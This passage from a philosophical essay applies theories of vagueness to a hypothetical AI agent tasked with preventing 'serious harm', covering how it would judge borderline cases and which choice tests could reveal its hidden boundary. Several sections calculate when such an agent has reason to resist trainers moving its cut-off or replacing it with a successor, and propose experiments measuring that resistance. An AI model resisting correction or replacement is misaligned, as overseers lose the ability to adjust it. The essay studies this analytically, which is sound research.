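$$u(x \wedge B_x) > u(y \wedge B_x) = u(y \wedge B_y) > u(x \wedge B_y) = u(x \wedge B_x),$$

which is impossible. So a defender of Indifference has to say either that no exact outcome is ever borderline better than another, or that it isn't rational to want whichever is better. Spencer finds the first option incredible and the second very costly. The defender could still let people care about some exact relation that always coincides with being better, but this doesn't satisfy him, because the person is uncertain about what is better and that is what they want to go by.

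Spencer is most confident about truth. If Harry is a borderline case of baldness, then on the view that some propositions are vague, the exact facts may leave open whether the belief that he is bald is true. It still seems reasonable to prefer a true belief to a false one. A defender of Indifference might say that we really care about having good evidence, but Spencer replies that people care about evidence because they care about truth. The defender might instead say that we care only about truths that the exact facts settle. But if Harry has less hair than another borderline man, we should be more confident that Harry is bald than that the other man is, even though the exact facts settle neither case. We would have no reason for this difference if only settled truths mattered.

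Whether an AI agent should care about its boundary depends on why it wants to prevent serious harm. If it cares about what injuries do to people, its goal resembles the concern about pain, and it needs to know only the grade of the harm. If it wants to follow a moral rule against causing serious harm, the agent resembles Darryl, and after causing a harm of grade 54 it might reasonably care whether it had broken the rule.

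An agent that only wants to carry out its instructions seems to be in a different position. Dougherty imagines someone who has to fetch "the red object" and finds two borderline cases. This is frustrating but not a deep dilemma, because the person has received a bad command. An instruction to prevent serious harm has the same defect in borderline cases. A truth-seeking agent is easier to classify, because if someone asks it whether a harm of grade 54 is serious, it may care whether its answer is true even if it has no other interest in the boundary.

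Spencer offers no general account of which vague things are worth wanting for their own sake, and doubts that there is one. He also says that rejecting Indifference makes it more doubtful that vague propositions exist, since Bacon used Indifference to explain what they are. That would suit an epistemicist who thinks vagueness exists only in language.

### Caring about more and less

There may be a simpler explanation of why the boundary seems not to matter. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (Chappell 2016) responds to Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who hold that most of our projects are vague. Their main example is writing a book, where it is vague how good is good enough and how long is too long. Chappell thinks a writer normally wants the book to be better rather than worse and finished sooner rather than later. Every improvement then has some value, and the writer can trade quality against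 time without a line between good enough and not good enough.

Other examples work the same way. Someone who wants a restful night's sleep but also wants to stay up late is weighing more rest against more time awake in the evening. A man who fears baldness fears what other people will think of his hair, and a bald patch may lower their opinion of him more than a receding hairline would. Chappell trusts that no sane person has a basic desire not to fall under the English word "bald". A shepherd who builds a cairn to guide him in the hills needs a pile of stones he will notice, and doesn't care whether it qualifies as a cairn.

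Chappell suggests that when we describe a project in vague words, we should check whether we are loosely describing a graded desire about whatever underlies those words. He allows one possible exception, a child on a first flight who wants to be inside a cloud. The child does seem to care about clouds as such, and it might be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one.

On this account, an agent with the goal of preventing serious harm should care about how severe harms are. Preventing a harm of grade 54 is slightly better than preventing one of grade 53, and it makes no further difference if the boundary of "serious" lies between them. This goal seems more sensible than one with a sharp boundary, and is probably closer to what developers mean. It also satisfies Indifference, because everything the agent wants depends on exact facts.

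The trade-off between severity and effort could still reintroduce vagueness, because an agent with limited resources needs to know how severe a harm must be to justify intervening, and "justify" is as vague as "serious". Chappell accepts that two goods may be only roughly comparable, but holds that this doesn't make either of them vague. An epistemicist will probably say that the agent's exchange rate between the two goods has an exact value that the agent can't discover. Even so, a small mistake about the rate matters little, because it changes the agent's decisions only about harms that are barely worth preventing or fall just short of it.

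### Moving the boundary from 53 to 56

Suppose the agent intervenes above 50 and believes that the boundary of its value could be anywhere from 40 to 60. Trainers then move the boundary from 53 to 56 and teach the agent's successor to intervene above 56. Whether the agent has a reason to resist depends on which of these concerns it has.

An agent with de re concern wants to prevent harms above the particular cut-off it has now, which is in fact 53. By that standard, the successor fails each time it ignores a harm between 53 and 56. The agent doesn't know the cut-off, but by the earlier formula it expects 1.8 extra misjudged cases per 100, so it has a reason to resist. By the true boundary, the agent and its successor make equally many mistakes, because the agent needlessly prevents harms from 50 to 53 and the successor wrongly ignores those from 53 to 56. The agent's reason to resist therefore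 comes from its uncertainty about the old boundary, and knowing the truth would remove it.

An agent with de dicto concern wants to prevent whatever "serious" covers. If the trainers' verdicts fix what the word means for the agent, the word's boundary is now at 56, so a successor that starts there makes no mistakes and the agent has no reason to resist. But if the agent goes by the public meaning, the trainers have changed the successor's conduct without changing what "serious" covers, and the agent has the same reason to resist as before.

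An agent whose goal follows the word's meaning has the same drawback as one that wants to prevent whatever its trainers count as serious, because it would be glad to see the word's boundary rise. Spencer finds this preference about thresholds bizarre. Designers could avoid it by having the agent judge all outcomes by what the word means now, but the agent's concern would then be de re.

An agent with graded concern needs a different calculation. Suppose that preventing a harm is worth its grade and that each intervention costs 50. Intervening in a harm of grade $s$ then gains $s - 50$, so the agent acts above 50, as before. If harms are spread evenly over the scale, a successor that starts at $t$, above 50, gives up

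$$\int_{50}^{t} (s-50)\,ds = \frac{(t-50)^2}{2}$$

per 100 cases. For a successor at 56, this is 18. The agent's interventions gain 1,250 per 100 cases in total, so it would lose about 1.4 per cent of the good it does.

| What the agent cares about | How it sees a harm of grade 54 that the successor ignores | Its reason to resist a successor at 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms above its present cut-off (de re) | A failure | An expected 1.8 extra misjudged cases per 100 |
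| Harms that "serious" covers (de dicto) | No failure if the word now begins at 56 | None if the word has moved too |
| How severe harms are (graded) | A loss of 4, against a loss of 50 for a harm of grade 100 | A loss of about 1.4 per cent of the good it does |

The de re agent's interventions save an expected 45 misjudged cases per 100, so its loss of 1.8 is 4 per cent of the good it expects to do. The graded agent loses a smaller share because borderline harms matter less to it than the worst ones, while the de re agent counts a harm of grade 61 as heavily as one of grade 100. Both would strongly resist a successor whose boundary is at 80, since the de re agent would lose about 56 per cent of the good it does and the graded agent 36 per cent. Graded concern therefore makes an agent more tolerant of small corrections, but the agent still has reason to resist large ones.

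### Reasons that nobody could know

Even if the agent cares about its boundary, the boundary might not give it reasons, because the agent can't know where it lies. Dougherty describes someone who needs a taxi to keep a promise to be punctual. If epistemicism is right, there is an exact sum up to which they must be willing to pay, and no amount of reflection could reveal it. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Judith Jarvis Thomson, object to unknowable obligations because they think moral facts must be able to guide action, and a fact that nobody can know can't do that. If they are right, the seriousness of a harm of grade 54 gives the agent no reason to prevent it.

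Constantinescu (2014), in *Moral Vagueness*, thinks this version is too easy to answer, because people often have to act on what they believe when they don't know. He considers justification a deeper problem. In his example, a therapist has promised to spend Saturday with his family but goes to help a distressed patient. Suppose he may stay for exactly four hours, and one nanosecond more would be wrong. That fact is supposed to be a reason for him to leave, yet he can never be justified in believing that he ought to leave at that moment. Constantinescu proposes that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it can feature in a justification that they know or could know with the best possible powers of reasoning. On his account, epistemicism conflicts with this condition because better reasoning doesn't remove the need for a margin for error.

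Under the rule, only harms from about 60 up would give the severity agent reasons, because it can know that those are serious. A harm of grade 54 would no longer give it any. Moving the boundary to 56 would then affect its reasons only if the borderline range also moved. If the range shifted to between 43 and 63, the harms from 60 to 63 would stop giving the successor reasons. The agent would still face an unknowable line, because it can't know exactly where its knowledge of serious harm begins.

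One epistemicist reply starts from Williamson, who allows that a far more capable being might know where the boundaries lie. Hawthorne, who names both Dougherty and Constantinescu among his targets, adds that we could then learn borderline facts from its testimony, if it had proved reliable about things we could check. That would satisfy a rule that requires only that the facts be knowable in ideal conditions. The reply is weaker if those conditions improve only the agent's reasoning, because being told the answer isn't a way of reasoning better.

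Hawthorne also points out that someone may know a fact under one description but not another. He stipulates that "Roger" names the number 1 if he is happy and 0 if he isn't. If he is a borderline case but is in fact happy, then "Roger is 1" may state the same fact as "1 is 1", which everyone knows. In the same way, if "this harm is serious" states the same fact as "this harm has a grade of at least 53", an agent that reads a grade of 54 already knows the fact. The agent then technically meets the rule, but it doesn't know that the fact bears on its goal, so it still can't use the fact to justify intervening.

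A more useful reply is that the agent's reason can be a fact it knows. It knows that a harm of grade 54 has a 0.7 chance of being serious, and that intervening needlessly is as bad as missing a serious harm. These facts justify intervening even if the harm turns out not to be serious. The same goes for resisting the successor at 56, since the agent can work out the expected loss of 1.8 without knowing the boundary. Abe can likewise weigh the chance that he has stayed too long against the good he is doing.

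The objection is also weaker for an agent than for Abe because the agent's reasons come from its own goal, not from independent moral facts. However, *Anti Luminosity and Anti Realism in Metaethics* argues that the attitudes on which normative facts depend, on many views, need not be transparent to the people who have them. An agent's goal could likewise give it reasons that it can't fully identify.

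Constantinescu has a second objection, which credences don't answer. He imagines a woman called Mia who wakes up with perfect moral discernment. She would have to praise Abe for leaving one nanosecond before the limit and blame him for leaving one nanosecond after it. He thinks this is wrong because it breaks a rule of proportion: if one set of properties depends on another, two things can't differ greatly in the first without differing greatly in the second. A pencil, for example, can't go from writing well to being useless because one atom changes slightly. An epistemicist could reply that a single vote can decide an election, but that happens because a rule makes the vote decisive, and nobody has made such a rule for injuries.

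The severity agent breaks the rule of proportion if it counts every missed serious harm equally. Ignoring a harm of grade 53 is then as bad as ignoring one of grade 100, while ignoring a harm of grade 52.9 isn't bad at all. According to Dougherty, an epistemicist may have to accept that the line between permissible and wrong actions matters less than we usually think, because a tiny difference can decide which side an action falls on. An agent with graded concern already treats its boundary this way, since it considers a harm of grade 53 only slightly worse than one of grade 52.9.

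## What behaviour can show about hidden boundaries

Epistemicists and their rivals agree about every clear case, and nobody can check which of them is right about a borderline one. But they give different advice about how to choose in borderline cases, so an agent's choices there might reveal whether it treats its value as having an unknown boundary or no exact boundary.

An agent that meets a harm of grade 50 either intervenes or doesn't, so one choice reveals very little about where its boundary lies, and any evidence has to come from many choices. *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) uses the fact that we must either act or not act to argue against David Barnett, who thinks that when it is indeterminate whether something is true, we should make it indeterminate whether we believe it. Someone who wants red things still has to either take a borderline red one or leave it, so it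 is hard to see what behaviour would go with such a belief.

### Repeating the same choice

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) adapts a case from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet, a machine that will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can make a small investment now that will pay Omega thousands, or spend the money on a party before he goes in. The table gives each outcome's value to Alpha.

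| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet had a 50 per cent chance of destroying Alpha and producing someone else, he could average the two columns. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. Williams thinks we have no such rule for combining the columns when it is indeterminate who Omega is.

To find out how Alpha treats the question, Williams imagines varying the prize and repeating the offer, either to duplicates of Alpha or to Alpha himself with his memory wiped each time. Alpha might invest every time, however small the prize, or never invest, however large it is. He might invest only when the prize is above a certain size. Or he might sometimes invest and sometimes reject the same offer.

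Which pattern is reasonable depends on the theory of vagueness. Alpha treats Omega as someone else if he never gives weight to Omega's interests, and as himself if he always does, so either way the case no longer looks indeterminate. Ordinary uncertainty would produce a tipping point. Williams argues that anyone who accepts the tipping point without being an epistemicist has to hold that truth comes in degrees. That would leave philosophers who keep classical logic but reject hidden boundaries with only the inconstant pattern. He offers this as a reason to explore inconstancy, not as proof that it is right.

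Nobody can duplicate Alpha, but developers can start any number of copies of an AI agent from the same state, with no memory of what the others did. Suppose that they do this with two versions of the severity agent, and that a needless intervention is again as bad as a missed serious harm. The uncertain agent treats its boundary as an unknown fact and spreads its credence evenly from 40 to 60. The unsettled agent treats every boundary in that range as acceptable and thinks no fact makes one of them correct.

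Williams considers two rules for an agent whose boundary is unsettled. Caprice allows any act that is best on at least one acceptable boundary. Under Randomize, the agent chooses at random, with each act's chance equal to the share of acceptable boundaries on which it is best. A harm of grade 45 is serious on a quarter of the boundaries, so a quarter of the copies that follow Randomize will intervene, while every copy of the uncertain agent will ignore the harm.

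Varied behaviour doesn't prove that an agent is unsettled. Copies of the uncertain agent will also differ if they misread the grade, and a language model's answers can vary because the software that runs it usually picks each word partly by chance. Developers can remove these causes by giving the agent exact grades and turning off random word selection, but turning it off might also remove the randomness that Randomize needs.

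### Adding a small bonus

Ruth Chang objects that a penny should not oblige anyone to choose the arts charity over the one for homeless people. Her objection suggests a more direct test, which philosophers call sweetening. Suppose the developers offer the agent a choice between a successor that intervenes above 45 and one that intervenes above 55. Each is expected to misjudge 6.25 cases per 100, so the uncertain agent is indifferent between them. The developers then add a bonus to the successor at 45, worth as much to the agent as avoiding 0.1 misjudged cases per 100. This lowers its expected loss to the equivalent of 6.15 misjudged cases per 100, and every copy of the uncertain agent should choose it.

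For the unsettled agent, this bonus hardly matters. If the boundary is at 43, the successor at 45 was already better by 10 cases per 100. If it is at 57, the successor at 55 is better by 10, and a bonus of 0.1 doesn't make up the difference. The bonus changes the verdict only for boundaries between 50 and 50.05. In general, a bonus of $\beta$ below 10 makes the successor at 45 best on a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{40}$$

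of the acceptable boundaries.

| Bonus for the successor at 45 | Copies of the uncertain agent that choose it | Copies following Randomize that choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any share, since the options tie | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 9.9 | 100% | 74.75% |
| Above 10 | 100% | 100% |

The jump at the end occurs because the successor at 55 is better by exactly 10 cases wherever the boundary lies above 55. This also helps distinguish an unsettled agent from an inattentive one. An agent that overlooks small bonuses should respond fully once the bonus is large enough to notice, but with a bonus of 5, more than a third of the unsettled copies still choose 55.

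We would also expect indifference to a bonus if the two successors were on a par in Chang's sense. Williams suspects that his account would fit the view that such cases come from indeterminacy in value, but notes that Chang argues against that view. So the test can show that an agent isn't maximising a single expected value, but it can't show why.

The opposite result is also ambiguous. Caprice permits either successor, so an agent that follows only Caprice could habitually take whichever one carries a bonus, and would then choose exactly as the uncertain agent does.

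### An option that no boundary recommends

Other choices can expose even an agent with this habit. Williams describes doctors treating a patient who, after an accident, is a borderline case of being alive. The best life support is so expensive that it is worth using only if they are highly confident that the patient is alive, but they also have a cheaper, less effective kind. The cheaper kind is a sensible compromise if the doctors are merely uncertain whether the patient is alive, but Williams argues that it is definitely wrong if the matter is indeterminate. On any acceptable way of drawing the line, the patient is either alive and should get the best treatment, or dead and should get none.

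Developers could give the severity agent a choice like this by adding a partial intervention. Suppose that ignoring a serious harm loses 10, intervening fully in a harm that isn't serious also loses 10, and intervening partially loses 3 either way. The uncertain agent should choose the partial intervention when its credence that the harm is serious is between 0.3 and 0.7, which means at grades from 46 to 54. The unsettled agent should never choose it, because whichever boundary we pick, one of the other options has no loss.

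| Grade of the harm | Uncertain agent | Copies following Randomize |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Ignores it | 10% intervene fully, 90% ignore it |
| 48 | Intervenes partially | 40% intervene fully, 60% ignore it |
| 50 | Intervenes partially | 50% intervene fully, 50% ignore it |
| 58 | Intervenes fully | 90% intervene fully, 10% ignore it |

Williams points out that options of this kind are always available for testing an uncertain agent. Suppose one act is worth 1 if the harm is serious and 0 if it isn't, and another is worth the reverse. If the agent's credence that the harm is serious is $p$, the better of the two has an expected value of $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is less than 1. A compromise worth slightly more than that in both cases, but still less than 1, then has the highest expected value even though it isn't best in either case.

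Tossing a coin is also a compromise. Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to randomize. Someone with two equally attractive cupcakes can just take one without deciding to toss a coin. At grade 50, the uncertain agent has an expected loss of 5 whether it intervenes, ignores the harm or tosses a coin to decide, so a tiny bonus for using the coin should persuade it to do so. For the unsettled agent, the coin has an expected loss of 5 on every boundary, while the right act on that boundary has no loss. Each copy of the unsettled agent should therefore refuse the coin, although the copies will split evenly between the two acts, as if each had tossed one.

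Prices can reveal the same difference. Williams imagines a hidden colour patch that is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline red. If the uncertain person gives a borderline patch an even chance of being red, their credence that the hidden patch is red will be 0.75. On the rival view, their credence ought to be 1 or 0.5, depending on which side the borderline shade falls, and 0.75 is definitely wrong. Suppose developers ask copies of the severity agent to put a price on preventing a harm that is equally likely to have grade 50 or 70. If prevention is worth 1 when the harm is serious and nothing otherwise, the uncertain copies will all offer up to 0.75. Some of the unsettled copies will offer up to 1, and the others up to 0.5.

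The difference also affects how careful an agent is. If causing serious harm is prohibited, and a breach is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the uncertain agent refuses tasks that cause harm above grade 41. But an agent following Randomize isn't uncertain about any given boundary, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect it. At grade 45, three quarters of its copies go ahead with the task, even if a breach is a thousand times as bad as a needless refusal.

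Williams draws a similar conclusion about life support. The ordinary argument for caution is that the doctors might be killing someone, and it works for the epistemicist as for anyone else who is uncertain. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the argument fails, and a neutral observer could not criticise the doctors either for keeping the life support on or for switching it off. So developers who want an agent to be careful near the edge of a prohibition have a reason to prefer one that treats the edge as unknown, whether or not epistemicism is true.

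### Sticking to an arbitrary choice

An agent that chooses at random each time risks undoing its own choices and losing something on each change, like the agent without a single credence that accepts a loss to move its cut-off and then another to move it back. Williams prevents this by having the agent discard, after each choice, every boundary on which that choice wasn't best. The agent then makes its later choices using only the boundaries that remain.

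Suppose an unsettled copy chooses the successor at 45 over the one at 55, with no bonus for either, and so discards the boundaries above 50. The developers then offer a bonus of 0.1 for switching to 55. Switching is best only on boundaries between 49.95 and 50, so the copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of accepting. A copy of the uncertain agent that picked 45 to break the tie learned nothing about its boundary from that choice, so it should accept the bonus every time.

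The same rule makes the agent's verdicts depend on the order of the questions. Williams applies it to a row of 99 borderline colour patches running from red to orange. Under the rule, someone who judges them one at a time and has called the first 90 red has a 9 in 10 chance of calling the 91st red, although most people shown that patch on its own would say it isn't. He is impressed by how well this matches the pressure people feel to keep giving the same answer.

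For the severity agent, suppose that harms come only in whole-number grades and that the acceptable boundaries are the twenty numbers from 41 to 60.

| How the developers reach grade 45 | Chance that the unsettled agent calls it serious |
|---|---|
| They ask about it alone | 25% |
| They work down from 60, and the agent has called every harm so far serious | 83% |
| They work up from 40, and the agent has called no harm so far serious | 6% |

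The uncertain agent should give the same answer in all three cases, because its earlier answers are not evidence about where the boundary lies.

Order effects are weak evidence by themselves. A language model's answers depend on the earlier conversation, so it may repeat a verdict simply because it has just given it. Williams also admits that people don't quite follow his rule, which requires them to keep their earlier answers. Once they have switched from "red" to "not red", they often go back and reclassify the last few patches they called red.

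The philosopher Adam Elga raised a more serious problem. Suppose Alpha can also take a few extra dollars and face the same choice in five minutes. Waiting seems obviously right, since he will have the same options and more money. But Alpha knows that he will choose at random then. If Omega is Alpha, waiting is worth 56 and investing now is worth 100. If Omega is someone else, waiting is worth −94 and rejecting now is worth −90. Waiting is best in neither case, so if Alpha follows the rule, he turns down the extra money.

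Williams accepts that Alpha ought to wait and that the rule needs repair. One repair is to let Alpha choose a plan, such as waiting and then investing, which is worth 101 if Omega is Alpha. But if the later offer depended on some unlikely event, Alpha would have to plan for that event too, and no limited agent can plan for everything. Another possibility is that the agent makes a real judgement when it acts, though on an arbitrary basis. Elga has objected to a similar idea on the grounds that the agent's beliefs would change without its having learned anything.

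An agent that gives up a bonus to choose its successor today, when it could choose tomorrow on the same terms, is probably not treating its boundary as an unknown fact, because an uncertain agent has no reason to hurry. But an agent that waits could be either uncertain or unsettled, since an unsettled agent might be able to plan ahead.

### Asking the agent

Developers could also ask the agent about its boundary, for example whether it is at 53. With the same twenty whole-number boundaries, the uncertain agent has credence 0.05 that it is, and should reply that it probably isn't but might be. According to Williams, an agent that follows Randomize would be much more definite. The answer is no on nineteen of the twenty boundaries, so 95 per cent of the copies would deny both that the boundary is at 53 and that it might be. The other 5 per cent would say outright that it is at 53. Copies of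 both agents would agree that the boundary is somewhere in the range.

Williams counts this in his favour, because people usually find it absurd, not just improbable, that one shade is red and the next, which looks exactly the same, isn't. An epistemicist would say that people are mistaking a very small chance for no chance.

On a view that Williams associates with Hartry Field, belief should aim at definite truth, so we should reject an indefinite claim as firmly as a definite falsehood. An agent that followed this rule would reject both "a harm of grade 50 is serious" and "a harm of grade 50 is not serious". If it also counted only definite mistakes as losses, it would see no loss in any cut-off from 40 to 60, so the smallest bonus would persuade it to move from 50 to 59. The uncertain agent expects that move to add about 4 misjudged cases per 100, so it would need a bonus worth more than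 those errors. Of the unsettled copies choosing between successors with cut-offs at 50 and 59, a little over a quarter would choose 59, with or without a small bonus.

An AI agent's reports about its boundary are probably worse evidence than its choices. A language model learned to talk about vague words from human writing, including the work of philosophers who defend each of these views. It might say the boundary could be at 53 because epistemicists say such things, and still choose like an unsettled agent.

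### Why the tests don't find the boundary

In the example the boundary is at 53, but neither agent's responses to the tests depend on this number. Testing copies of the uncertain agent at every grade would reveal only its switching point, 50, which depends on its credences and on how bad its mistakes are. Copies that follow Randomize have no single switching point. The share of them that intervenes rises evenly from grade 40 to grade 60.

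Adding more copies doesn't help if the goal uses the public meaning of "serious". A million copies of one agent might show very precisely how that agent uses the word, but its public meaning also depends on how other people use it.

The tests don't establish that there is a boundary. An agent that accepts degrees of truth would choose the partial intervention at grade 50, as the uncertain agent does, because it would treat the harm as half serious. An agent that cares only about how severe harms are might also choose it, if the severity happened to balance the downsides of intervening there. The test therefore counts against one kind of unsettled agent, but a hidden boundary is only one of several remaining possibilities.

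An unsettled pattern of choice wouldn't prove that there is no boundary. Williams's rules concern how an agent ought to choose if its value is indeterminate, and an agent can be wrong about its own value. An agent whose training gave it a hidden boundary might still have learned to treat borderline cases as open, and another might agonise over a boundary that doesn't exist. Williams also argues elsewhere that different kinds of indeterminacy call for different attitudes, and his theory with Barnes recommends ordinary uncertainty.

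The differences in choice still matter to the philosophical dispute. Williamson argued that a view on which every statement is true or false, but some are indeterminate, collapses into his own, because its claims about indeterminacy would still be true if "indeterminate" meant "unknowable". Williams answers that the two views imply different advice about belief and action. If he is right, the disagreement about hidden boundaries is partly about what to believe and do in borderline cases. An agent's behaviour can then show which advice it follows, but not which advice is correct.

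Behaviour can also provide evidence about what an agent's goal depends on. Schoenfield imagines Cheryl and her partner agonising over whether it would be permissible to abort a fetus at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist brings them surveys of how their community uses "permissible", and they find that the abortion is permissible on every reading consistent with that usage. Schoenfield thinks this is the wrong way to resolve a moral question, although a sensible way to settle whether someone is bald.

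Developers could give the severity agent a similar survey about "serious". If the survey settles that harms of grade 48 and above are serious, and the agent lowers its range and switching point accordingly, its goal probably follows the public meaning of the word. An agent that cares about severity itself would have no reason to change, and one that is trying to follow a moral rule might treat the survey as other people's opinions. The result would help explain how the agent would react to a modification, though the agent could not learn from any survey where in the remaining range the boundary lies.

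### Testing whether ignorance weakens resistance

The severity calculations make a prediction about resistance that developers could test without locating the boundary. Suppose an agent's credence is spread evenly over a range of width $w$, it now acts from the midpoint, and the developers propose to move its cut-off by 5 points. If $w$ is at least 10, the agent expects the move to add

$$\frac{25}{w}$$

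misjudged cases per 100. With the usual range of 20 points, this is 1.25. The less the agent knows about its boundary, the less it has to lose from a change of this size, and the less it should give up to prevent it.

| Width of the borderline range | Most the uncertain agent should give up to avoid the change | Copies following Randomize that accept the change, if resisting costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
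| 40 | 0.625 cases per 100 | 44% |
| 20 | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 0 (boundary known) | 5 | 0% |

To run the experiment, the developers would train several versions of the agent on examples that leave wider or narrower ranges of harm unsettled. They would tell each version about the planned change and measure what it would give up to avoid the change. They would also have to confirm that the training had altered the agent's uncertainty and little else, perhaps by checking that the range of grades over which it favoured the partial intervention had widened or narrowed accordingly.

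Resistance might also fall because an agent that is less sure of its boundary thinks the developers know better. The developers could separate the two explanations by telling some copies that a random number generator picked the new cut-off. These copies would have nothing to learn from the cut-off, but the calculation would still predict less resistance from those with wider ranges. If wider ranges reduced resistance only when the developers had chosen the cut-off themselves, deference would be the better explanation.
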